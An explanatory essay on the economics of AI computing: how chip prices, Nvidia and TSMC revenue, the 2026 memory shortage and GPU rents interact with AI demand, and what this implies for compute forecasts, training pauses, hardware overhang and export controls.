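Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. They have to train many experimental models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

Kaplan's own earlier research shows that small experiments can mislead. In 2020, a team led by Kaplan published formulas for dividing compute between model size and training data that favoured larger models. Two years later, another team found that developers should increase both equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that trace the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The benefit of this correction grew as models did, and it accounts for the 3.7-fold gain in Gundlach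 and colleagues' total.

Anthropic's budget also suggests that final training runs use only a small part of its computing. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 of the $20,000 chips from the earlier example, running for 100 days. Buying those chips new would cost about $580 million. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Much of the rest must go to serving customers, so the share left for research is unclear, but a model whose final run used little compute may still have taken much more to develop. A small model may also learn from the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the figures would not have included the larger model's compute.

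It is harder to say how much slower algorithms would improve with less compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which algorithmic progress depends on spending on compute, so it slows when compute grows more slowly. But they assume this link rather than test it. Compute and the length of the tasks that AI can complete have both grown steadily since 2019, so researchers cannot use these data to separate the effect of compute from that of time. The same problem makes Wright's law hard to distinguish from Moore's law.

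Researchers also need things other than compute. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI tools make engineers at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent, partly because engineers are just one input and faster engineers still have to wait for their experiments to run.

### How early results attracted money

Rising budgets accounted for the largest share of compute growth, and they depended partly on what researchers had already achieved with cheap hardware. The first six models of 2010 in Epoch AI's data all came from universities and took between 3.5 × 10^14 and 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP to train. Even the largest of these training runs would have taken less than a day at the rate AlexNet's two gaming cards achieved in 2012.

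Epoch AI suggests that developers saw good results from larger networks and quickly built bigger clusters of GPUs, but that growth slowed beyond about 10^22 FLOP because they then needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch is not confident in this explanation, but the costs make it plausible. A training run of that size takes about 22,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's. Finishing it in three months would have taken around 2,700 of the cards AlexNet used, at a cost of more than $1.3 million before adding computers, networking or electricity. Only a company or a very well-funded laboratory could afford that many, though a student could afford the cards for AlexNet.

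Cheap early hardware therefore mattered more than its share of the arithmetic suggests. If AlexNet had needed an $80,000 cluster of CPUs, fewer groups would have tried such networks, and companies would have had less reason to think that larger ones were worth the money. A 40-fold cost advantage equals about two and a half years of growth at 4.4-fold a year. Losing that advantage could have delayed progress by longer than this if budgets had also started to rise later, or by less if a rich company had stepped in. Google might have done so, since it was already training large networks on CPUs.

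## What happens when AI becomes the chip industry's main customer

For most of the history of computing, AI developers bought so few chips that their orders hardly affected prices. They and the companies that run AI for the public now buy most of what Nvidia, the leading chip designer, sells. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93 percent. AI purchases now influence how many factories chip makers build and, until those factories open, how much other people pay for a laptop or a games console.

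### One large buyer and everyone else

A large new buyer affects the others in two opposite ways. Suppose that memory factories can make at most 100 million modules a year. Phone and computer makers want 120 − 2p million modules when the price is p dollars, so the price settles at $10. AI companies then order 30 million modules and will pay almost anything for them. That leaves 70 million for everyone else, so the price rises to $25, where the other buyers' orders fall to 70 million.

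At $25 a module, a new factory is very profitable. Suppose manufacturers keep building factories until the price falls to the full cost of a module, including its share of the factory. Suppose also that this cost drops from $10 to $8, because manufacturers gain experience from the extra output and spread fixed costs over more buyers. Phone and computer makers then buy 104 million modules, more than they did before the AI companies arrived.

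In this example, phone and computer makers pay an extra $15 on each of 70 million modules during the shortage, or $1.05 billion a year. Afterwards they save $2 on each of 104 million, or $208 million a year, so they need about five years of savings to recover the cost of one year of shortage. The savings may also come later than they expect. If AI companies want 60 million modules by the time output reaches 134 million, only 74 million remain for phone and computer makers, and the price is still $23.

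### Who pays for chips now

Nvidia's other businesses have kept growing, but much more slowly than its sales to data centres. The company now reports those businesses together as "Edge Computing", which includes personal computers, consoles, workstations, mobile base stations, robots and cars. Nvidia recalculated the figures in the first three rows of the table to match the new categories.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue ($ billion) | Edge Computing ($ billion) | Edge Computing share |
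|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 26.0 | 3.5 | 13% |
| April 2025 | 44.1 | 5.0 | 11% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 6.4 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 8.2 | 7% |

As Wccftech points out, the new categories don't show how much of this comes from games. The last separate figure covers the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, when Nvidia (2026) reported record gaming revenue of $16.0 billion out of a total of $215.9 billion. It spent $18.5 billion on research and development that year, so gaming revenue could no longer pay for its new designs even if the cards cost nothing to make.

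AI buyers pay far more than the cost of making the hardware. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, so the products it sold for $115.8 billion cost it about $29 billion. At the 35 percent margin it earned in 2008, when it sold mostly to gamers, the same products would have brought in about $45 billion. The 2026 shortage cannot explain most of the difference, since the margin was already 73.4 percent a year earlier. Nvidia's strong position in AI chips and its accompanying software probably matter more.

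Only a small part of that money pays for developing the next chips. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, while it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases. Its orders to suppliers do more than its research budget to finance new capacity. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. A supplier with a firm order of that size can build a factory at much less risk, as chip makers could when NASA and the Air Force committed to buying early integrated circuits.

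TSMC depends less on AI. In the third quarter of 2025, high-performance computing brought in 57 percent of its revenue and phones 30 percent, Tom's Hardware reported, with cars and connected devices at 5 percent each. High-performance computing includes more than AI. Revenue from phone chips rose 19 percent that quarter as Apple launched new models. Over the next year, TSMC's quarterly revenue grew by about two-fifths, from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the company's record profit to demand for AI.

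AI developers are starting to pay for factories that phone makers will also use, much as phone makers once paid for processes that AI developers used later. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on TSMC's October 2026 results call, the company still plans to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. That is more than the $52 billion to $56 billion in VectorShift's summary. TSMC has about 25 building projects under way, and its chief executive expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to become a bigger business than the current 2-nanometre generation.

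### The memory shortage

In 2026, AI demand harmed other chip buyers most clearly by making memory scarce. The high-bandwidth memory used for AI is made of DRAM, so a manufacturer that uses more of its wafers for AI has fewer left for the memory in phones and computers. Micron, one of the largest memory makers, told investors that demand for both DRAM and flash storage greatly exceeded supply, and that it expected the market to stay tight beyond 2027. It attributed the shortage to AI demand and limits on how fast the industry can expand.

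Some customers are paying in advance to secure supplies. Micron has signed 16 long-term agreements that guarantee it at least $100 billion in revenue. S&P Global (2026) reports that customers backed these with $22 billion, including about $18 billion in cash deposits. The deposits are tied to "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants the chips. Micron can spend the deposits as it likes, so they help pay for new capacity. Smaller buyers who cannot make such commitments have to compete for the remaining chips.

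The shift toward AI customers affected makers of graphics cards early. Nvidia's finance chief warned in the *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* that supply constraints would hold back gaming in early 2026 "and beyond". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that chip makers were serving AI customers first, and that analysts thought Nvidia might not launch a new gaming GPU and console sales would probably suffer. By August, Nvidia was telling investors that high prices for memory and complete systems had slowed sales of consumer PCs, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says it would be making a whole lot more money*.

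The size of the damage is uncertain because Nvidia has stopped publishing the gaming figure that would show how far sales to consumers fell. Its Edge Computing revenue still rose 27 percent in the year to that quarter and 42 percent in the year to the next one, because sales of professional workstations more than made up for weak consumer sales. Phones contain the same kinds of memory, so their makers face the same rise in costs and must either raise prices or accept lower profits. Business equipment has also become more expensive. NetApp, which sells data storage systems, had raised its prices by February and said it might raise them again, according to MarketBeat (2026).

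By the end of the year, the shortage no longer affected every kind of memory equally. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the price of a standard DRAM chip for immediate delivery rose 1.7 percent in November, while that of a flash chip fell 15 percent, its third straight monthly fall.

### What it costs to rent a chip

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and rents rose in 2026. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that the price of renting Nvidia's B200 without a long contract rose 28 percent between May and November. Rents for older chips also rose, though more slowly. In November alone, the price of renting Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, from smaller cloud companies rose 4.4 percent, according to EconoTimes. Computers usually lose value quickly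 as they age, so a rising rent for a chip more than six years old is a strong sign of scarcity.

The level of rents is less certain than the direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the middle advertised price was $3.53, 29 percent higher. The two measures cover different suppliers and periods, and advertised prices may include offers that nobody accepted. The late-November prices in the table are only a rough guide, because their source, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), does not say where its data came from.

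| Chip | Rent per hour | Change in one week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100 but has more and faster memory. If these prices are right, renters paid more than twice as much for an H200 as for an H100 just to get the better memory. The B200 rented for 3.2 times as much as the H100, although Nvidia rates it as only about 2.3 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. A developer who needed 16-bit arithmetic and could manage with the H100's memory would have paid about 40 percent more per calculation on the B200. The B200 makes more sense for running large models with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot process directly.

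Rents can rise even while chips become cheaper to make. They depend on what users will pay for existing chips, so a fall in manufacturing cost affects rents only when it leads to more chips. New chips were slow to arrive in 2026 because suppliers had no spare capacity. "Everybody is really running flat out," Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August, according to Fortune (2026). Better models also raise rents. If a better model lets a company earn $6 from an hour on a chip that used to earn it $3, the company can bid more for that hour.

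### Cheaper AI on more expensive chips

The price of using AI fell during the same months. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to EconoTimes, paid use of large AI models rose 79 percent in tokens from October to November 2026, but the average price per token fell 39 percent, so total spending rose only 8 percent.

A service can charge less while paying more for its chips if it gets more tokens from each one. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that time, the rent is $1 per million tokens. If the rent rises to $4 but a smaller model and better software raise output to 12 million tokens an hour, the rent per million tokens falls to 33 cents. Nvidia says that Blackwell Ultra, the chip design behind the B300, cuts the cost of running AI agents by up to 35 times compared with the H100's generation. This is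 the seller's best case, but even a tenth of that gain would outweigh the recent rise in rents.

The average price can also fall without any model becoming cheaper, if customers switch to models that were already cheap. From October to November, spending rose by only about a tenth of October's average price for each extra token. If no company changed its prices and existing customers bought as before, almost all the new use must have been of very cheap models. EconoTimes mentions growing use of two such models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 39 percent fall is therefore poor evidence of how fast the cost of running any particular model is dropping.

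### Everyday AI in place of games

Games helped AI because millions of people with no interest in neural networks paid for suitable chips. People who use AI to draft emails or translate web pages could now pay for chips that help the developers of frontier models. Whether they do depends on how much of the industry's computing goes to such uses, and on who ends up with the money.

Nvidia does not report sales for training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). It reports that $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter came from public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. But those companies use the same kinds of chip to train models, answer customers' questions and recommend videos, so the figure does not show how much they spent on each use.

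Final training runs appear to take only a small share of Anthropic's budget. At a rental price of $2.95 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $205 million, though a few very large models may have used far more compute. Even five runs of that size in one quarter would have left about nine-tenths of the company's budget of roughly $10 billion for research and serving customers. Outsiders would find it much harder to separate spending on research from spending on serving customers.

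Nvidia expects inference to be a large market. In February 2026 it promoted its Rubin generation by promising to cut the cost of each token by up to ten times. It also paid $13 billion in connection with Groq, an inference chip designer whose technology it had licensed. That sum was over two-thirds of Nvidia's research spending that year. Frontier developers gain if these efforts lead to better general-purpose AI chips. They gain less if inference moves to chips that cannot train models, such as Google's first TPU, because everyday users would then help pay for factories and memory but not for the processors used in training.

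Revenue from cheap models can cover the cost of chips even though each token brings in little money. At 20 cents per million tokens, a chip that produces 20 million tokens an hour earns $4 an hour, about a dollar more than the rent of an H100. The chip maker benefits whichever company sells the tokens, but a frontier developer whose customers switch to a cheaper rival has less money to train its next model.

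Unlike gamers, who paid for their cards with their own money, AI companies get part of what they spend from Nvidia and other investors, who expect revenue to catch up. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Subtracting the $390 billion for supplies leaves $150 billion for customers. Nvidia also bought $17.5 billion of shares in private companies during its 2026 fiscal year and announced an investment in Anthropic.

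Like games, everyday AI therefore increases the volume of chip sales, but much less of its benefit is a spillover. The company selling a chatbot is often also training the next frontier model, so it keeps the profit and can plan its chip purchases for both uses. The two uses also compete for chips during a shortage. A researcher who bought a gaming card in 2010 did not leave any gamer without one, but an AI company in 2026 that uses more chips to serve customers may have fewer for research.

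### Temporary shortage or lasting change

High prices in 2026 may simply reflect the time it takes to build factories. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027, and an additional plant for its 3-nanometre process should open in the first half of 2028. Renters seem to expect prices to ease somewhat by then. Between May and November, the hourly price of renting a B200 rose 28 percent without a long contract, 22 percent on a 12-month contract and 14 percent on a 24-month contract. If the 12-month and 24-month rates were similar in May, the implied rent for the second year rose by only about 6 percent. The falls in B300 rents and flash prices also suggest that high prices may be temporary, though the B300 figure covers a single week.

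One reason the change could last is that demand may keep growing faster than supply. In August, Nvidia forecast growth of 70 percent for its next fiscal year, which roughly matches 2027, and raised the forecast in November. Analysts expect TSMC to spend $75 billion to $90 billion on factories and equipment in 2027, up 21 to 45 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Nvidia can also grow by charging more, and factories take years to open. But if AI companies' orders grow at close to the rate Nvidia forecast, they could fill the new plants as soon as the plants open, as in the example where the price stayed at $23.

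Rising costs would be harder to reverse than a shortage. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, with a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent. That implies costs of about $37 billion, up 27 percent from the previous quarter, while revenue rises 12 percent. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following year. Some of the increase may come from starting production of Vera Rubin, a complex new system, and that part should fade. But memory speed per dollar was improving slowly even before the shortage.

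Prices in 2028 will be a better test of whether the shortage was temporary than prices in 2026. If it was, rents per calculation should fall when the new factories open, starting with old chips like the A100, and ordinary DRAM should become cheaper too. If rents stay high while Nvidia's margin shrinks, the cause is more likely to be higher production costs. If rents stay high and the margin does not shrink, either demand still exceeds supply or Nvidia has too little competition. The evidence so far makes a shortage lasting until about 2028 more likely than a permanent end to falling prices, mainly because suppliers are building so much and rents on longer contracts have risen less. But Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so a developer could go through an entire generation before prices fall.

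AI companies may also have ordered too much. If so, they would bear part of the loss under the take-or-pay contracts, but the factories would remain, and phone and console makers could buy the spare output cheaply.

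## What spillovers imply for forecasts and for attempts to slow AI

Anyone who forecasts AI from how much compute developers can afford has to predict the price of compute. A government considering a pause in frontier training would want to know how much chips would improve during it. Both need some idea of what happens to chip prices when a large group of customers stops buying.

### Two ways to forecast the price of compute

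A forecaster can predict the price of compute by extending its past trend, or by making it depend on something people do, such as making chips or funding research. The two methods give similar forecasts as long as production and research grow at their usual pace, but the forecasts differ if a policy changes that pace. For policy questions, Lafond and colleagues favor Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, provided that experience causes costs to fall.

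Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report, which Open Philanthropy published in 2020, estimates how much compute it would take to train AI that transforms the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the report assumes that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. This formula depends only on time, but the reasoning behind it also depends on sales. Cotra explained how price-performance might rise 144-fold in about 20 years by multiplying 3 for better transistors, 6 for designs suited to deep learning, and three factors of 2 for savings that become possible once designs change less often. Those savings include economies of scale, which require many buyers.

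Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, tested Cotra's model with predictions from a 2022 tournament. Predictions from the superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years. Compute would then become 68 times cheaper from 2025 to 2050, compared with about 1,000 times at Cotra's rate. At the growth rates in Cotra's model, that 15-fold difference amounts to three to five years. Using all the superforecasters' inputs moved the median date much further, from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years.

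### Forecasts based on research spending

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy also published, replaces the price trend with a rule that price-performance doubles a set number of times whenever cumulative spending on semiconductor research doubles. Davidson calculated that number by dividing the growth rate of price-performance by the growth rate of cumulative spending. The figures in the table come from the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the study, and the growth rates are continuously compounded.

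| Period | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in price-performance | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% a year | 61% a year | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson used the last figure, 5.2. It probably overstates the effect of research, because the calculation leaves out sales and production experience, which were growing over the same years.

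The rule responds slowly to new money. Davidson supposed that once governments and companies recognised AI's economic potential, yearly research spending would grow by 17 percent a year instead of about 5. Cumulative spending includes decades of earlier research, so its growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10 percent.

Davidson's model gives a median date of 2043 and Cotra's gives 2053, under the same assumptions about how much compute the most advanced AI needs. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending on training. The research rule contributes to the six years because it lets AI improve chips, so chip progress can accelerate in a way that a fixed trend would rule out. In the median simulation, the doubling time for price-performance falls from 3.1 years a decade before AI can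 do all cognitive work to 0.3 years just one year before.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, also makes hardware progress depend on research:

yearly growth in price-performance = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

where H is the price-performance already reached, R is research spending, and θ, φ and λ are constants. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. With λ at 0.5, an illustrative value, halving research spending slows progress by 29 percent. Users choose their own values and run simulations, so GATE does not give one forecast to set beside the other two. An optional setting represents spillovers by having investors ignore part of the benefit that their research brings to others, so that they spend too little on it.

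None of the three models makes the price of compute depend on how many chips factories have produced. So far, this has done little harm to the usual kind of forecast, much less than underestimating algorithmic progress has. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on both price-performance and spending, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year when the actual rate was nearer 200 percent. Putting newer estimates into Davidson's model moves its date to 2030.

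### A two-year halt to frontier purchases

The choice matters more for a forecast of what a halt would do. In an invented scenario, the cumulative output of AI chips normally quadruples in two years, from 1 million to 4 million. A halt to purchases by frontier developers removes 30 percent of the new output, so factories make 2.1 million new chips instead of 3 million, and cumulative output reaches 3.1 million.

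Under Wright's law with b at 0.36, close to the value Goldberg and colleagues found for foundries, the cost of a chip would fall to 4^(−0.36), or 61 percent of its starting level, without the halt. With the halt, it falls to 3.1^(−0.36), or 67 percent. The halt therefore makes chips 10 percent more expensive and delays the fall in their cost by about four and a half months. Under a pure time trend, the cost falls to 61 percent whether or not the halt takes place.

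This calculation's most important omission is the research that frontier developers' purchases pay for. Davidson's rule gives a rough estimate of the effect. If cumulative research normally grows by 5 percent a year and the halt removes 30 percent of new research spending, the cost of compute falls to 69 percent of its starting level instead of 59 percent.

| What lowers the cost | Cost after two years, no halt | Cost after two years, with halt | Extra cost |
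|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 61% | 61% | none |
| Cumulative output | 61% | 67% | 10% |
| Cumulative research | 59% | 69% | 16% |

The last two effects overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Much of the research effect would come after the halt ended, because chips that go on sale in the next two years depend mostly on research companies have already done.

Other omissions exaggerate the halt's effect. Because AI chips share production lines with other chips, a foundry's total experience might grow by only 20 percent a year. Losing 30 percent of new output would then raise costs by only 3.5 percent. In a shortage like the one in 2026, other customers would buy much of the capacity that frontier developers gave up, so output would hardly fall and those customers would pay less than before.

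### Cheaper hardware at the end of a pause

If chips keep improving while frontier training stops, developers can train much larger models once they are allowed to resume. People who study AI policy call this a hardware overhang. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities, which governments then lift completely. If compute per dollar grew by 41 percent a year during the ban, as it has on average for Nvidia's data-centre chips, the same budget would buy 5.6 times as much compute at the end.

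Ordinary uses of chips make the problem harder to avoid. A ban on training frontier models would leave people free to play games, buy phones and use existing AI systems, and their spending would still fund chip factories and new designs. Heninger looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. A reader on the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which "will keep getting cheaper regardless of whether we pause frontier AI".

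Some people concluded that developers should train the largest models they could as early as possible, so that little unused hardware would remain for a sudden jump. There was room for such a jump, since Davidson estimated in 2022 that the largest training run could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold just by using a larger share of existing computing power. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this plan as suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make very capable AI safe. Davidson also warned that larger training runs might attract more investment and bring dangerous systems sooner.

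The stored-up hardware could undo some or all of the delay from a pause, depending on how fast developers progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. In one, developers quickly catch up to where they would have been, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, they continue at the old rate, so a five-year pause delays all later progress by five years. The actual outcome would probably fall between these extremes.

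The growth rates given earlier allow a rough estimate of the delay from a five-year ban. Cheaper hardware has supplied about 23 percent of the growth in training compute, so five years of hardware improvement would equal about 1.2 years of normal growth. A developer who returned with its old budget would still be 3.8 years behind in training compute. If researchers had also kept improving algorithms threefold a year, the delay in capability would shrink to about 2.2 years, or to 1.7 years at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. The actual delay would be longer in both cases, because the ban would stop many of the large experiments that researchers use to test new methods, and researchers would have to learn how to train at the new scale.

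Budgets might jump as well, if companies saved money during the pause or investors rushed in afterwards. Spending it quickly would be difficult. In GATE, expanding the stock of compute too fast raises the cost of each addition. In a simplified form of its equation, buyers pay this multiple of the normal price:

((1 + g)^χ − 1) / (χ × g)

where g is the yearly addition as a share of the existing stock and χ measures how quickly bottlenecks grow. With χ at 3, an illustrative value, adding half of the existing stock costs 1.6 times the normal price, while adding twice the stock costs 4.3 times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* likewise estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

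If a pause covers only frontier training, developers could keep buying chips to serve customers, then switch some of them to training as soon as it ends. Such a pause would therefore leave developers with more hardware for training than one that also covered chip purchases.

AI's own share of chip demand partly answers the overhang argument. Data centres bring in more than nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue, so stopping their purchases would also slow the improvement of chips. In 2012, stopping them would have made no difference, because gamers were paying for that improvement. A ban on frontier training would stop only part of data centres' purchases, so this answer applies better to a broad pause than to the narrow one that most overhang arguments are about.

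A pause also gives people time to work on safety. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less useful. The estimates above support the weaker claim, since a five-year pause gains some time, but less than five years. To show that a pause is harmful, one would have to argue that the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

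The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that safety research may be most valuable when researchers can study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and rapid progress shortens that period. A government could make the period longer by raising the limit on training gradually instead of removing it in one day. The government would need to keep to that plan despite pressure from developers who already had the chips to go faster.

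### Restricting less powerful systems

If ordinary uses make frontier AI cheaper, a serious attempt to slow AI might restrict those uses too. In the invented scenario, suppose everyday AI accounts for another 30 percent of new chip output, and governments stop those purchases as well. Cumulative output then reaches 2.2 million chips instead of 3.1 million, and the cost of a chip falls to 75 percent of its starting level instead of 67 percent.

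Under the wider ban, frontier developers would pay 13 percent more for compute after two years, so a given budget would buy 12 percent less. With training compute growing 4.4-fold a year, that loss equals about one month's growth. Applying Davidson's research rule in the same way adds another five weeks of delay. Even if the two effects added up in full, the ban would set frontier training back by little more than two months.

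In return, people would give up two years of new capacity for services such as translation and speech recognition. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a small model can run on a gaming computer, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together and only a few companies can afford one. Extending the restriction to games and phones would take more away from people and require more policing.

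Restricting everyday AI would hurt frontier developers mainly by taking away their customers, whose payments help fund training. Rising budgets have contributed more to the growth of training compute than falling prices, so losing this revenue could delay developers by much more than two months. But a government willing to go that far could limit large training runs directly and let people keep the services they already use.

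A better reason to extend limits to smaller training runs over time is that a given capability becomes cheaper to achieve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The richest developers use the same improvements to build more capable models, so dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first at the companies that spend most and spread later.

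A cap on frontier training would hold back the leading developers, but others could still catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern for tasks with a natural ceiling on performance, such as reading handwritten digits, where leaders soon have little left to gain and smaller developers reach the same level. By the end of a pause, many more developers could be close to the frontier than at the start.

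A fixed limit on compute would also become weaker each year. At late-2026 rents, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $205 million. If price-performance keeps growing by 41 percent a year, the same run would cost about $37 million after five years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed to a third each year, matching the original model would cost about $150,000 and use far less compute than the limit allows. A government that wanted to keep such models from becoming widely available would have to lower the limit over time, or test what models can do instead of counting FLOP.

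Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the largest developers first, because this can cover the most severe risks for a time. Governments could require those few companies to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, then use the delay before others catch up to prepare defences. Where attackers have a lasting advantage, as they may in biotechnology, governments might have to restrict the spread of the capability. Publishing a model's parameters removes the delay, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

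### Export controls and learning across borders

In 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. These two kinds of restriction can have opposite effects on learning.

An example with invented quantities, based on Goldberg and colleagues' foundry study, shows how a ban on chip sales could affect production costs. Suppose Chinese foundries have made 1 million wafers with some process, Taiwan's have made 5 million, and Chinese customers are about to order another million. If Taiwan makes the new wafers, Chinese foundries end up with the equivalent of 1.84 million wafers of experience, because foreign wafers count for only about a seventh as much as their own. If a ban moves the whole order to China, they end up with 2.7 million. Their cost per wafer is then 13 percent lower than if Taiwan had filled the order, and Taiwan's is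 6 percent higher.

Restricting equipment and technical help has the opposite effect, because it can cut off what Chinese foundries learn from abroad. If they lost all of it, their experience would fall from 2.7 million to 2 million and the cost advantage would shrink from 13 percent to 3 percent. This is an extreme case, since engineers do not forget what they have already learned. The effect also depends on what the formula's foreign term measures. Equipment controls could stop most of the benefit if foreign production helps Chinese foundries mainly because toolmakers improve their machines and sell them everywhere, but much of it would continue if the main reason is that engineers change jobs and customers share what they know.

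The study's price data end in 2019, before these controls, so it cannot measure their effect. Its formula also covers only processes that a foundry can run. Without the machines for a newer process, a foundry gains no experience with it, and that could matter far more than a 13 percent difference in cost.

Even successful controls would mostly delay a given capability rather than prevent it. If controls doubled what a country's developers paid for compute, and price-performance there still improved by 41 percent a year, those developers would need two years to make up the difference. If their algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, they would need about six months.
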